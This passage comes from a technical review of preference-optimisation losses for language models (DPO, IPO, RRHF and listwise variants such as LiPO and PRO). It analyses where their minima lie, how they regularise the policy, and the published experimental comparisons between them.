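Preferences among the first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reported that, with the regularisation strength set to 0.1, IPO selected y₄ and DPO selected y₁. They attributed DPO's result to the 99% win rate of y₁ over y₂, which the log-odds scale magnifies.

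If all pairs are equally common, the table alone does not lead to that result. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one. With a uniform reference model, DPO therefore ranks the responses by average win rate, which is 69% for y₄ and 50% for y₁. IPO ranks them by the same averages, so the two methods should agree on the winner and differ only in how strongly they favour it. At 0.1, IPO would give y₄ about 78% of the probability and DPO more than 99%. Something outside the table, such as uneven sampling of the pairs, must explain the reported disagreement.

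Even where these experiments are sound, their results may not carry over to language models, because the policy had only three logits. The intervals across seeds were very narrow, but the seeds changed only which pairs went into each batch, so the narrow intervals show little more than that the optimiser reached the same point each time. Training was also extremely long for such a small problem. With batches of nine and a dataset of three pairs, the policy saw each pair about 54,000 times, whereas a language model typically sees each pair only a few times.

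The bandit also differs from a language model in scale. In a three-response bandit, dropping one response moves a third of the probability elsewhere. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability of −18, or about 15 in a billion. A policy could drop that response, keep everything else in proportion, and minimise the DPO loss while staying almost identical to the reference model. But gradient descent cannot change one response in isolation, because all responses share the same parameters. The effect on a language model therefore depends on how much other text changes too, which experiments on a bandit with independent logits cannot measure.

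### What the comparisons leave open

IPO does not always regularise the policy towards the reference model, although Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues claimed that it does because it controls the gap. The gap fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of compared responses. In their example with three responses, suppose that the data compare only y₁ and y₂, and y₁ always wins. When τ is 1, every policy whose probabilities for y₁ and y₂ are in the ratio 62 to 38 minimises the IPO loss. One such policy gives 99% of its probability to y₃, which nobody has judged.

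That policy can never maximise the objective behind IPO. Its KL divergence from a uniform reference model is about 1.04, and a win rate cannot exceed 1, so no gain in win rate can offset the penalty. Minimising the loss therefore no longer maximises the objective it was derived from once some responses are missing from the data, as they always are for a language model.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* proposes, as a remedy, a separate loss term that raises the likelihood of the text used to train the reference model.

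In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) formalised the concern about missing responses by bounding the KL divergence between the learned policy and a benchmark policy that minimises the loss on every possible pair at once. The bound loosens when the data poorly cover the responses that the benchmark policy would give. It also loosens when the loss has little curvature, meaning the loss hardly changes as the gap moves away from its best value.

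IPO has a clear advantage in curvature. Its squared loss is equally curved everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens exponentially as the gap grows. With β at 0.1, a gap of 60 gives a DPO loss of 0.0025 and a gap of 80 gives 0.0003, so two very different policies can have almost the same loss. However, the squared loss assumes that the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues considered less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model.

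They also tested the theory on Reddit summaries, using T5, a language model with 770 million parameters. They trained it with the logistic and squared losses, each with and without a reference model. Without one, the gap is log π(y_w) − log π(y_l). By the end of training, the average gap was about 73 for both logistic versions and under 5 for both squared versions. Both logistic versions improved and then collapsed, while both squared versions stayed stable. Removing the reference model made the squared-loss summaries slightly but consistently worse. In this test, the shape of the loss mattered more for stability than the reference model did. The test covered only one small model on one task, and another language model judged the summaries.

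### Where a finite minimum lies

A loss with a unique, finite minimum can still lead to a policy that a developer would not choose. *Explicit Preference Optimization* studies a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, that depend on how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It proves that if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Hu and colleagues proved much the same theorem a year earlier, but the two papers share three authors, so they amount to one analysis.

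The reason is that h starts at zero however good the reference model is, and changing h can almost always reduce both losses. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the reference model already produces them in a 73 to 27 ratio. With β at 1, DPO settles at a gap of 1, where its implicit reward predicts the 73% preference. This gap adds to the first response's existing lead, so the split becomes 88 to 12. IPO with τ at 1 overshoots less and ends at 77 to 23.

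Whether the overshoot is a fault depends on the goal. The theorem covers any ideal policy that keeps some variety, and the paper's ideal policy reproduces the spread of human preferences. A developer who wants the model to give the most popular answer as often as possible would welcome the overshoot, which the RLHF objective also produces.

In one of the paper's bandit tests, the ideal policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the preferences match those proportions. With a regularisation setting of 0.00001, DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the first response, and at very large settings both return to the reference model. Changing the setting affected DPO here because the test used exact preference probabilities, such as a two-thirds chance that the first response beats the second, rather than single labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* and *New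 Desiderata* each propose a new loss that avoids these problems, so their own methods pass the criteria they set.

The choice of responses to compare also moves the minimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no fixed way of sampling responses guarantees that IPO will give the top rank to a response that beats every other. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. With equal sampling, B has an average win rate of 63% and A has 53%, so IPO favours B, even though A beats B in most comparisons. IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than one-ninth of the samples. When preferences have a consistent strength along a single ranking, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model, IPO always gets the order right, but sampling the best responses more often can widen the gaps between them and make the policy less varied.

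The same paper also considers repeated rounds of training, in which a developer gathers new comparisons from the latest model and makes that model the new reference. Each round then limits the distance from the previous model only. In the two-response example above, with uniform sampling, every round at a τ of 1 adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the preferred response. Ten such rounds give that response a probability of 0.993, the same as a single round at a τ of 0.1. The paper proves that with a consistent ranking this process ends with all the probability on one response. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can cycle indefinitely. Both patterns appeared in simulations with preference probabilities built from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. The simulations applied the IPO formula for 3,000 rounds to sets of four responses and did not train a language model. Keeping part of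 the weight on a fixed reference model, or choosing a larger τ, made the process more stable.

### RRHF without a reference model

Yuan and colleagues' reason for leaving out the KL penalty, that it serves no purpose once the responses are fixed, is half right. In PPO, the penalty helps to stop the policy from finding new text that fools the reward model. In standard RRHF, the reward model only scores responses that already exist, so the penalty is not needed for that purpose. (Yuan and colleagues also tried a version that samples during training, where this no longer holds.)

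But the penalty also limits how much the final model differs from the initial one. Training changes the policy's probabilities from the start, even if nobody samples from it. Using a fixed set of responses makes this divergence hard to measure during training but does not keep it small.

The hinge loss is one of the other parts of RRHF that restrain the policy to some extent. Tang and colleagues compared the logistic and hinge losses by analogy with two classic classification methods, logistic regression and support vector machines. The two methods draw similar boundaries, but the logistic loss keeps pushing predictions to become more extreme, while the hinge loss largely avoids this. They were discussing the hinge loss in SLiC-HF. RRHF's version has no margin, so it stops pushing even sooner, but the probabilities of both responses can still drift a long way together without increasing the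 loss.

The SFT term pushes up the probability of the best response. Whether it also keeps the policy near its starting point depends on which responses it trains on. If it used random samples from the reference model, it would penalise distance from that model, because the average of −log π(y | x) over such samples equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. *Explicit Preference Optimization* builds a regulariser this way. RRHF trains on only the best response in each group. If all the candidates came from the reference model and the data were unlimited, the SFT term would lead to the best-of-n policy, which always gives the best of n samples. By the standard formula, that policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 for four candidates.

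With real data, each prompt has only one best response, and the SFT loss is lowest when the policy always gives that response. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability of −20, so the KL divergence at RRHF's minimum would be 20 on that prompt. This minimum is as degenerate as DPO's, and RRHF has no regularisation parameter τ that could change it.

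In practice, RRHF stays away from this minimum because training ends after a few passes through the data. Agarwal and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early is like limiting how far the parameters can move. But this limit depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and it does not set a fixed limit on KL divergence, because parameter changes of the same size can alter a model's text a great deal or hardly at all.

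Of the experiments in this theoretical work, Agarwal and colleagues' runs without a reference model come closest to RRHF. The stable runs suggest that such a policy can hold steady if the loss stops changing it at some point. But Agarwal and colleagues did not test RRHF itself, and their theory does not cover its length correction. To know how far an RRHF model has moved, a developer has to measure this on samples from the finished model.

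## From pairs to full rankings

A labeller who reads six answers to a prompt can rank all six, but the losses described so far use only two at a time. A developer can split a ranking of K answers into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and apply a pairwise loss to each, or fit the whole ranking with a single loss. RRHF as published takes ranked lists, and Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO for them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues defined IPO only on pairs, so its behaviour on a list has to be worked out from their loss.

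### DPO: the best response, then the best of the rest

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It describes a ranking as a series of choices, in which a labeller picks the best of all K responses, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If y₁ is the best response and y_K the worst, the probability of the whole ranking is a product:

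p(y₁, y₂, …, y_K in that order) = Π_k exp r(x, y_k) / [exp r(x, y_k) + … + exp r(x, y_K)]

Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The chance of picking the first response from all three is 0.67, and the chance of then picking the second over the third is 0.73. Only one response is then left, so the probability of the full order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. The reverse order has a probability of about 0.02.

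DPO's substitution works here exactly as it does for pairs. Writing each reward as β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x) multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels within each fraction. Let r̂_k stand for the implicit reward of y_k, β log[π(y_k | x)/π_ref(y_k | x)]. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability:

Listwise DPO loss = −Σ_k log(exp r̂_k / [exp r̂_k + … + exp r̂_K]), for k from 1 to K − 1

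With two responses, the sum has one term, −log(exp r̂₁/[exp r̂₁ + exp r̂₂]). This equals −log σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂), or −log σ(βh), which is the pairwise DPO loss.

The alternative is to add up the pairwise loss over every pair in the list:

All-pairs DPO loss = −Σ log σ(r̂_i − r̂_j), over all pairs where y_i ranks above y_j

The two losses already differ at the start of training, when all the implicit rewards are zero. For three responses, the listwise loss is log 6, because the model gives the six possible orders equal probability. The all-pairs loss is log 8, because it treats the three comparisons as independent coin tosses with eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles that no ranking can contain. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that the all-pairs loss is statistically less efficient because it ignores how the comparisons within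 a ranking depend on one another.

Any such advantage exists only when the data are finite or do not fit the model. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one response ranks above another depends only on their two rewards and equals the Bradley–Terry probability. If the model is right and the data are unlimited, both losses lead to the same rewards.

The two losses also push on the responses differently. At the start of training, the all-pairs loss for a list of three pushes the best response up and the worst down, each with a coefficient of β, and leaves the middle one alone. The listwise loss pushes the best up with a coefficient of 0.67β, the middle up with 0.17β and the worst down with 0.83β. The imbalance grows with the length of the list. With eight responses, the listwise loss pushes the worst down about twice as hard as it pushes the best up, because the best takes part in only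 one choice while the worst is a losing option in all seven.

Neither version fixes DPO's problem with unanimous labels. If a prompt has a single ranking, spreading the implicit rewards further apart always lowers the loss, so no finite rewards minimize it, whatever the value of β. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give a listwise loss of 0.72, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 give 0.013, and rewards of 20, 10 and 0 give about 0.0001.

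Rafailov and colleagues did not test the listwise loss. In their film-review task, they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts. These sets of four would have suited the listwise loss, but the researchers turned each one into six pairs.

### IPO: equal targets that cannot all hold

IPO gives every pair the same target gap, m = 1/(2τ). These targets conflict in a list because gaps add up. In the first bandit dataset, discussed earlier, a ranks above b and b above c, so if both of those gaps equal m, the gap between a and c is 2m rather than m. The full calculation for lists follows from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' loss, though their paper doesn't include it.

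Let u be the log-ratio gap between a and b, and v the gap between b and c. The gap between a and c is then u + v, and the all-pairs IPO loss is the sum of three squared errors:

(u − m)² + (v − m)² + (u + v − m)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2u + v = 2m and u + 2v = 2m, so u = v = 2m/3 and the gap between a and c is 4m/3. The gaps between adjacent responses are a third smaller than the target, and the gap between a and c is a third larger. When τ is 1, the gaps are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which give the probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% found earlier for a uniform reference model.

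This compromise is exactly the policy that maximises IPO's original objective, which is based on average win rates. Suppose that labellers always rank a over b over c, and that each response is compared equally often with all three, including itself, against which it has a 50% chance of winning. The average win rates are then (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. IPO's best policy has gaps equal to the differences in win rate divided by τ, which at τ = 1 are again 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Splitting a ranking into pairs with identical targets therefore gives the same best policy as the original objective, as long as all the pairs are present and have equal weight. The listwise DPO loss on the same single ranking would push the probability of a towards 1.

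The same argument works for any K. The responses end up evenly spaced, with a gap of 1/(Kτ) between neighbours and (K − 1)/(Kτ) between the best and the worst. The table gives these gaps for τ = 0.1.

| Responses in the list | Pairs | Gap between neighbours | Gap between best and worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 15 | 1.67 | 8.33 |
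| 8 | 28 | 1.25 | 8.75 |

A value of τ tuned on pairs therefore has a different effect on lists. At the same τ, the best and worst responses in a list of eight can move much further apart than the two responses in a pair, while neighbouring responses stay much closer together. The gap between the best and worst responses never exceeds 1/τ, however long the list.

The all-pairs loss also has a simpler form. Apart from a constant, it equals K times the sum over responses of

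(log[π(y_i | x)/π_ref(y_i | x)] − g_i/τ − c)²

where g_i is the win rate of y_i within the list and c is whatever number makes the errors average zero for that prompt. In effect, IPO on a list is a regression of each response's log-ratio on its win rate, with a free constant for each prompt. It can also use finer information than the order. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, give the example of two lists with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 in one and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in the other. A loss that uses only the order treats the lists as identical. With those labels in place of g and τ at 0.1, IPO's target gaps between neighbours would be 4.9 in the first list and 0.1 in the second.

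### RRHF: ranked lists from the outset

RRHF needs no extension. Its ranking loss is a sum over every pair in the list, and its SFT loss applies only to the top response:

RRHF loss = Σ max(0, s(y_j) − s(y_i)) − log π(y₁ | x), over all pairs where y_i ranks above y_j

Yuan and colleagues used six responses per prompt in most runs, which gives 15 hinge terms. They also tried using only the four sampled responses, which gives six terms, and only the two responses from the dataset, which gives one.

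Only pairs in the wrong order contribute to the ranking loss. Suppose three responses, from best to worst, score −1.8, −2.2 and −1.9. The best response already has the highest score, so both of its terms are zero. The other two are in the wrong order by 0.3, so the loss raises the middle response's score and lowers the worst one's until the two are equal. In a longer list, a badly misplaced response is corrected more strongly. If the best of six responses has the lowest score, five terms raise its score, while only one of those terms lowers the score of each other response.

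Once the whole list is in order, all 15 terms are zero and RRHF becomes plain SFT on the best response. The responses in second to sixth place affect training only while some pair is out of order.

The margins in BRIO, the summarisation loss that RRHF adapts, would have kept the list contributing to the loss for longer. In BRIO, the response in place i had to lead the one in a lower place j by at least (j − i)λ, so the best of six had to beat the worst by 5λ. Unlike IPO's equal targets, these margins are consistent with each other, because a lead of λ between each pair of neighbours satisfies all of them. They are also evenly spaced, like the gaps in the IPO solution above, with λ in place of 1/(Kτ). However, BRIO's margins are minimum leads in length-corrected log-probability, whereas the IPO gaps are exact values without that correction.

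Yuan and colleagues dropped the margins to avoid tuning λ, so six responses with identical scores have a ranking loss of zero. The SFT term then has to make the best response more likely than the others.

### Pairwise and listwise losses on the same lists

A longer list can help by supplying more responses and comparisons for each prompt, and by allowing a loss that takes the whole order into account. Liu and colleagues, at Google, separated these two effects by training with seven different losses on the same lists of eight responses.

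The lists came from an SFT model, a 770-million-parameter T5, given prompts from the Reddit summarisation data and the helpful part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. An 11-billion-parameter reward model then compared every pair of responses in each list. Each response's label ψ was its average probability of winning against the list, the same quantity as g in the IPO calculation.

Besides all-pairs DPO and listwise DPO, they tested a loss of their own called LiPO-λ. It comes from learning-to-rank, the field that develops methods for ordering search results. LiPO-λ is the all-pairs DPO loss with a different weight on each pair:

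weight = |2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| × |1/log(1 + place of y_i) − 1/log(1 + place of y_j)|

The places come from the policy's current ordering by implicit reward, so the weights change during training. The formula gives more weight to pairs with very different labels and to pairs that involve the top of the list. For example, if three responses have labels of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 and the policy already ranks them correctly, the pair of middle and worst gets the least weight. The pair of best and middle gets about 3.6 times as much, and the pair of best and worst gets about 8.6 times as much.

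The table shows the 770-million-parameter policy's win rates against the responses used to train the SFT model. Each dataset has two columns, one judged by the reward model that ranked the lists and the other by PaLM 2, a large Google language model.

| Loss | Reddit, reward model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-pairs DPO | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
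| Listwise DPO | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The Plackett–Luce loss had no advantage over treating all the pairs equally. LiPO-λ did better in every column, but its lead in the PaLM 2 column on Reddit is within the margin of error, about one percentage point either way for each figure. The reward-model columns deserve less weight because the same model ranked the training lists and chose which checkpoint to keep from each run.

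Human raters favored LiPO-λ more clearly. They saw one output from each of the three methods and chose the best. On Reddit they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO 19% and listwise DPO 16%, with no single winner in the remaining cases. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The methods' average quality ratings on Reddit were closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 out of 5. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.4 points on Reddit and 1.0 on dialogue, as judged by PaLM 2.

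Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They kept the English prompts with exactly three ranked responses, about 2,600 for training and 155 for validation. Judged by PaLM 2, LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1%, all-pairs DPO 25.5% and listwise DPO 23.5%. The best and worst results differ by only five or six of the 155 prompts, which is too few to rank the methods.

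The comparison did not include IPO. The most similar method tested was a squared loss that trained each response's implicit reward to equal its average win rate. It came last on both datasets, with PaLM 2 win rates of 39.9% on Reddit and 22.0% on dialogue. This is weak evidence against IPO on lists, because the squared loss sets a target for each reward, whereas all-pairs IPO constrains only the gaps between rewards for the same prompt. Win rates average 0.5 within a list, and β was 0.05, so the average target for the log-ratio was 10. Even a response that wins only one comparison in ten would have had a target of 2, making it about seven times as likely as before, which all-pairs IPO would not require.

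### Longer lists

When Liu and colleagues varied the number of Reddit summaries per prompt, most of the losses did better with more than two. All-pairs DPO improved too, which means much of the benefit of a list is available without a loss designed for lists. LiPO-λ was the only loss that improved steadily as the lists grew.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, had reported a larger benefit from lists about a month after DPO appeared. Their method, PRO, replaces the reward in the Plackett–Luce formula with RRHF's score s, the length-corrected log-probability. It adds an SFT loss on the top response and uses no reference model, so it falls between listwise DPO and RRHF. Liu and colleagues described PRO and listwise DPO as equivalent, but the loss they ran under both names used implicit rewards, so their results apply to listwise DPO and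 are only weak evidence about PRO as published.

PRO also has a temperature that depends on a reward model's scores. If two responses have similar scores, the temperature weakens the push to separate them.

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the Helpful and Harmless data. They first used the dataset's two responses per prompt, then added a third from either ChatGPT or Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. A reward model ranked each set of three. A different reward model produced the test scores below, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

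| Training method | Two responses | Third from Alpaca | Third from ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the best response | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| RRHF | 52.3 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

Adding a third response, from ChatGPT, raised every method's score. Plain SFT gained the most, at 15 points, compared with 12.6 for PRO and 11.4 for DPO. SFT trains only on the best response and ignores the ranking below it, so most of the improvement probably came from having a better answer to imitate rather than from the longer ranking.

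Song and colleagues' results give little support to their explanation for RRHF's lower scores, which was that its pairwise contrasts miss differences across a whole list. PRO led RRHF by 3.1 points with only two responses, when both methods are pairwise, by 3.3 points with the Alpaca lists and by 4.9 with the ChatGPT lists. Most of the lead must come from other differences between the methods, such as the shape of the loss or the weight on SFT, which was 0.05 in PRO for pairs and 1 in RRHF. PRO also led DPO by 2.6 points on pairs and 3.9 on the ChatGPT lists, but was slightly behind on the Alpaca lists.

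An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of PRO at a time, measures more directly what the lower ranks contribute. In one version, they kept only the first choice in the Plackett–Luce formula, which trains the model to prefer the best response to the other two but doesn't compare second and third place. The score fell from 58.7 to 58.1 on the Alpaca lists and from 68.0 to 67.8 on the ChatGPT lists, so with three responses, PRO could get almost all of its score from knowing only which one was best.

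The same ablation shows how much PRO depends on constraints from outside the ranking loss. Removing both the SFT loss and the temperature lowered the score to 32.3 on the Alpaca lists and 43.2 on the ChatGPT lists. BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell from about 22 to 2 on the Alpaca lists, a sign that the model was no longer writing normal replies. Removing either part alone did far less damage. One would expect this from a loss with no finite minimum and no reference model, though Song and colleagues attributed the drop to the heavy penalty on responses nearly as good as the best one.

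They also extended the lists to five responses. Scores generally improved with length, but the gain depended on the source of the added responses. Adding more than one Alpaca response helped little, while adding more ChatGPT responses kept improving the score. Variety also helped. At length four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of length, because PRO's SFT weight also increased with length, from 0.05 for pairs to 0.8 for lists of five.

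In a more recent comparison, Haldar and colleagues found that the listwise Plackett–Luce loss did better than the pairwise loss. For the UltraFeedback prompts, they collected one response from each of five models and ranked the five responses with a reward model. They then trained base models (those without instruction tuning) with pairwise and listwise DPO for the same number of steps. To test a model, they ordered the responses by length-corrected log-probability and calculated the Spearman correlation with the reward model's ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.03 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after listwise DPO. On two other models, the correlation was only about 0.005 higher with the listwise loss than with the pairwise loss.

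These differences are small, and equal steps may not mean equal data. If each batch holds the same number of examples, a listwise step covers five responses per prompt, while a pairwise step covers two. The measure also covers only how well a model orders existing responses, while users care about the responses it writes. Haldar and colleagues did judge responses that the models wrote, but that test compared only methods for ranked data and left out pairwise DPO. Listwise DPO came last of the four methods on all four models, with win rates of 49% to 69% over the untrained base models.

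The best methods in that test were two versions of the researchers' own loss, f-RPO. It takes one weighted average over the responses as winners and another over the same responses as losers, and trains the implicit reward to separate the two averages. A response's winner weight grows with the number of responses ranked below it, and its loser weight grows with how far it ranks below the winner. With five responses, the winner weights minus the loser weights are 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54, from first place to last. In the version that won on three of the four models, these net weights directly scale the push on each response, so the middle response is pushed very little.

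Haldar and colleagues found that both f-RPO and listwise DPO recovered the ranking better on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the number of responses per prompt increased.

### The price of a longer list

The amount of computation depends on how a developer processes the list. Every loss here needs one log-probability per response from the policy, so a list of eight needs eight passes through the model if all the pairs share them. Processing the 28 pairs independently takes 56 passes. Sharing saves computation but uses more memory, because the intermediate results for all eight responses must stay in memory until the loss is complete. Yuan and colleagues could fit only one prompt at a time on each of their 80-gigabyte GPUs, even with a 7-billion-parameter model and text cut off at 192 tokens. They combined the gradients from eight steps on each of eight GPUs to reach a batch of 64 prompts.

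How quickly the work of labelling grows with the length of the list depends on the labeller. A reward model that scores each response separately does K evaluations for K responses. The one that Liu and colleagues used compares two responses at a time, so doubling a list from 8 to 16 raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120. They suggested making only some of the comparisons and reconstructing the labels from those. Human labellers need to read the prompt only once, but each extra response still takes them time.

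The middle of a ranking is also its least reliable part. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1.1 and 1. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the second ranks above the third only 52% of the time. All-pairs DPO still gives this near-tie the same weight as the clear difference between first and last place, and with a single ranking it keeps widening the gap between the near-tied responses. All-pairs IPO stops at a finite gap, but it too spaces the responses evenly unless it uses win probabilities. RRHF stops once the responses are in the recorded order.

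Ties are a bigger problem, because a strict ranking must place one of two equally good responses above the other. Haldar and colleagues avoided this by keeping only rankings in which neighbouring responses had clearly different scores. Their results therefore come from much cleaner rankings than a human labeller would produce, and the advantage of the listwise loss could shrink or disappear on noisier ones.

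A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between longer lists and more prompts. Liu et al. and Song et al. both added responses to a fixed set of prompts, so their longer lists always came with more training text. Their results support collecting more responses when prompts are scarce, but do not show whether eight responses to one prompt are more useful than two responses to each of four prompts.

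## The authors' own experiments

The DPO and RRHF experiments, both published in 2023, used models of at most seven billion parameters and compared the methods mainly with PPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandits and left language model training to future work, so the results below cover only DPO and RRHF.

### DPO on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues designed their first task to measure how well DPO optimises the RLHF objective. GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, received the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The sentiment classifier that had generated the preferences also scored the trained models.

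The highest reward a policy can reach depends on its KL divergence from the reference model. Plotted against KL divergence, these highest rewards form a curve called the reward–KL frontier, and a good algorithm gets close to it. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs, varying the setting that controls how far each method lets the policy move from the reference model. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO, and KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average reward and KL divergence.

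DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also outperformed a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. That version optimized the true reward, so its exact solution would have the highest reward possible at its level of divergence. Because it scored below DPO, it must have stopped short of that optimum. The researchers had already tuned their PPO code beyond the standard version, but better tuning might still have closed the gap.

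The design can't show whether β keeps the policy near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argued that β has no effect at the minimum of the loss when labels are deterministic, as the classifier's labels are here. Since the measurements include a checkpoint every 100 steps, a point with low divergence may come from a large β or from early in a run. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which reuses this task, plots only the final checkpoint of each run, with one value of β per run.

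In later work on the same task, DPO does well, but other methods have scored higher. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that two variants of DPO that work token by token reached higher rewards than DPO while keeping KL divergence low. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports positive sentiment scores of 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty, 95.0 for DPO, and 98.3 for PPO with no KL penalty and a deliberately pessimistic reward model. Those scores don't account for KL divergence, so the model with the highest score may also have moved furthest from its starting point.

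### Summaries and dialogue

For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit TL;DR preferences and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with the ones Reddit users had written.

DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the output is. At 0 the model always writes the most likely next token, and at 1 it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best result also beat the best result from best-of-n sampling. The researchers had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

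The human study is a more direct test. Volunteers compared DPO and PPO summaries of 150 posts, with two people assigned to each pair. They chose DPO in 58% of 272 judgements. The 95% interval is about 51% to 65%, allowing for the fact that two judgements of the same pair tend to agree. DPO was probably better than this PPO model, but the margin is uncertain. The volunteers were students, recent graduates and visitors at Stanford, mostly computer scientists, and may not have judged as other readers would.

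The PPO model was also a fairly weak baseline. In a separate comparison, raters preferred the SFT model's summaries to the PPO model's 43% of the time, so PPO had improved only modestly on the model it started from.

When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO, the result depended on the prompt. DPO won 47% of the time when they asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when they also asked for precision and concision. They used the second prompt for their main results because it matched people's choices more closely. That was reasonable, but it moved DPO from slightly behind PPO to slightly ahead.

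They also tested both summarisers on news articles, which neither had trained on. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the articles' reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 26%, so DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar text.

The dialogue experiment has no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the Helpful and Harmless data and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. They tried a publicly available PPO model for the same data but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 sampling from an SFT model as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO matched or beat this method, which needs much more computation, and was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred answers.

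Those preferred answers set a low standard. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, 11, as the accurate one. Length may also have affected the results, because in the dialogue prompt GPT-4 was asked only which answer was more helpful. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training is sensitive to length, and describes a modified version that performed better with responses 10–40% shorter.

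### The loss without its weighting

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one:

naive loss = −log π(y_w | x) + α log π(y_l | x)

They called this baseline "unlikelihood" and tried values of α from 0.05 to 1. With α at 1, its update has the same direction as DPO's. Adding the reference model would make no difference, because its log-probabilities are constants and drop out of the gradient. The baseline lacks only DPO's weight, σ(−βh). Without it, the loss can keep falling indefinitely as the rejected response becomes less likely.

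On Reddit posts, a model trained this way wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. The researchers showed two such outputs and left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless. These failures support their claim that the weighting matters, but don't show that DPO's weighting is the best choice. A very small β would also remove most of the weighting's effect. With β at 0.001, the weight falls only from 0.50 to about 0.48 as the gap grows from 0 to 100.

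### RRHF against PPO

Yuan and colleagues used the Helpful and Harmless data with three starting models of seven billion parameters: LLaMA, Alpaca, and a version of Alpaca with further SFT on the dataset's preferred responses. The same public reward model ranked the training responses, supplied the reward for PPO and scored the results. Using one reward model throughout made the comparison with PPO fairer, but a high score may mean only that a method has learned this reward model's biases.

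The table gives the average proxy reward. For each prompt, RRHF trained on the dataset's two responses and four generated by diverse beam search, which looks for several probable responses that differ from each other.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with further SFT | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

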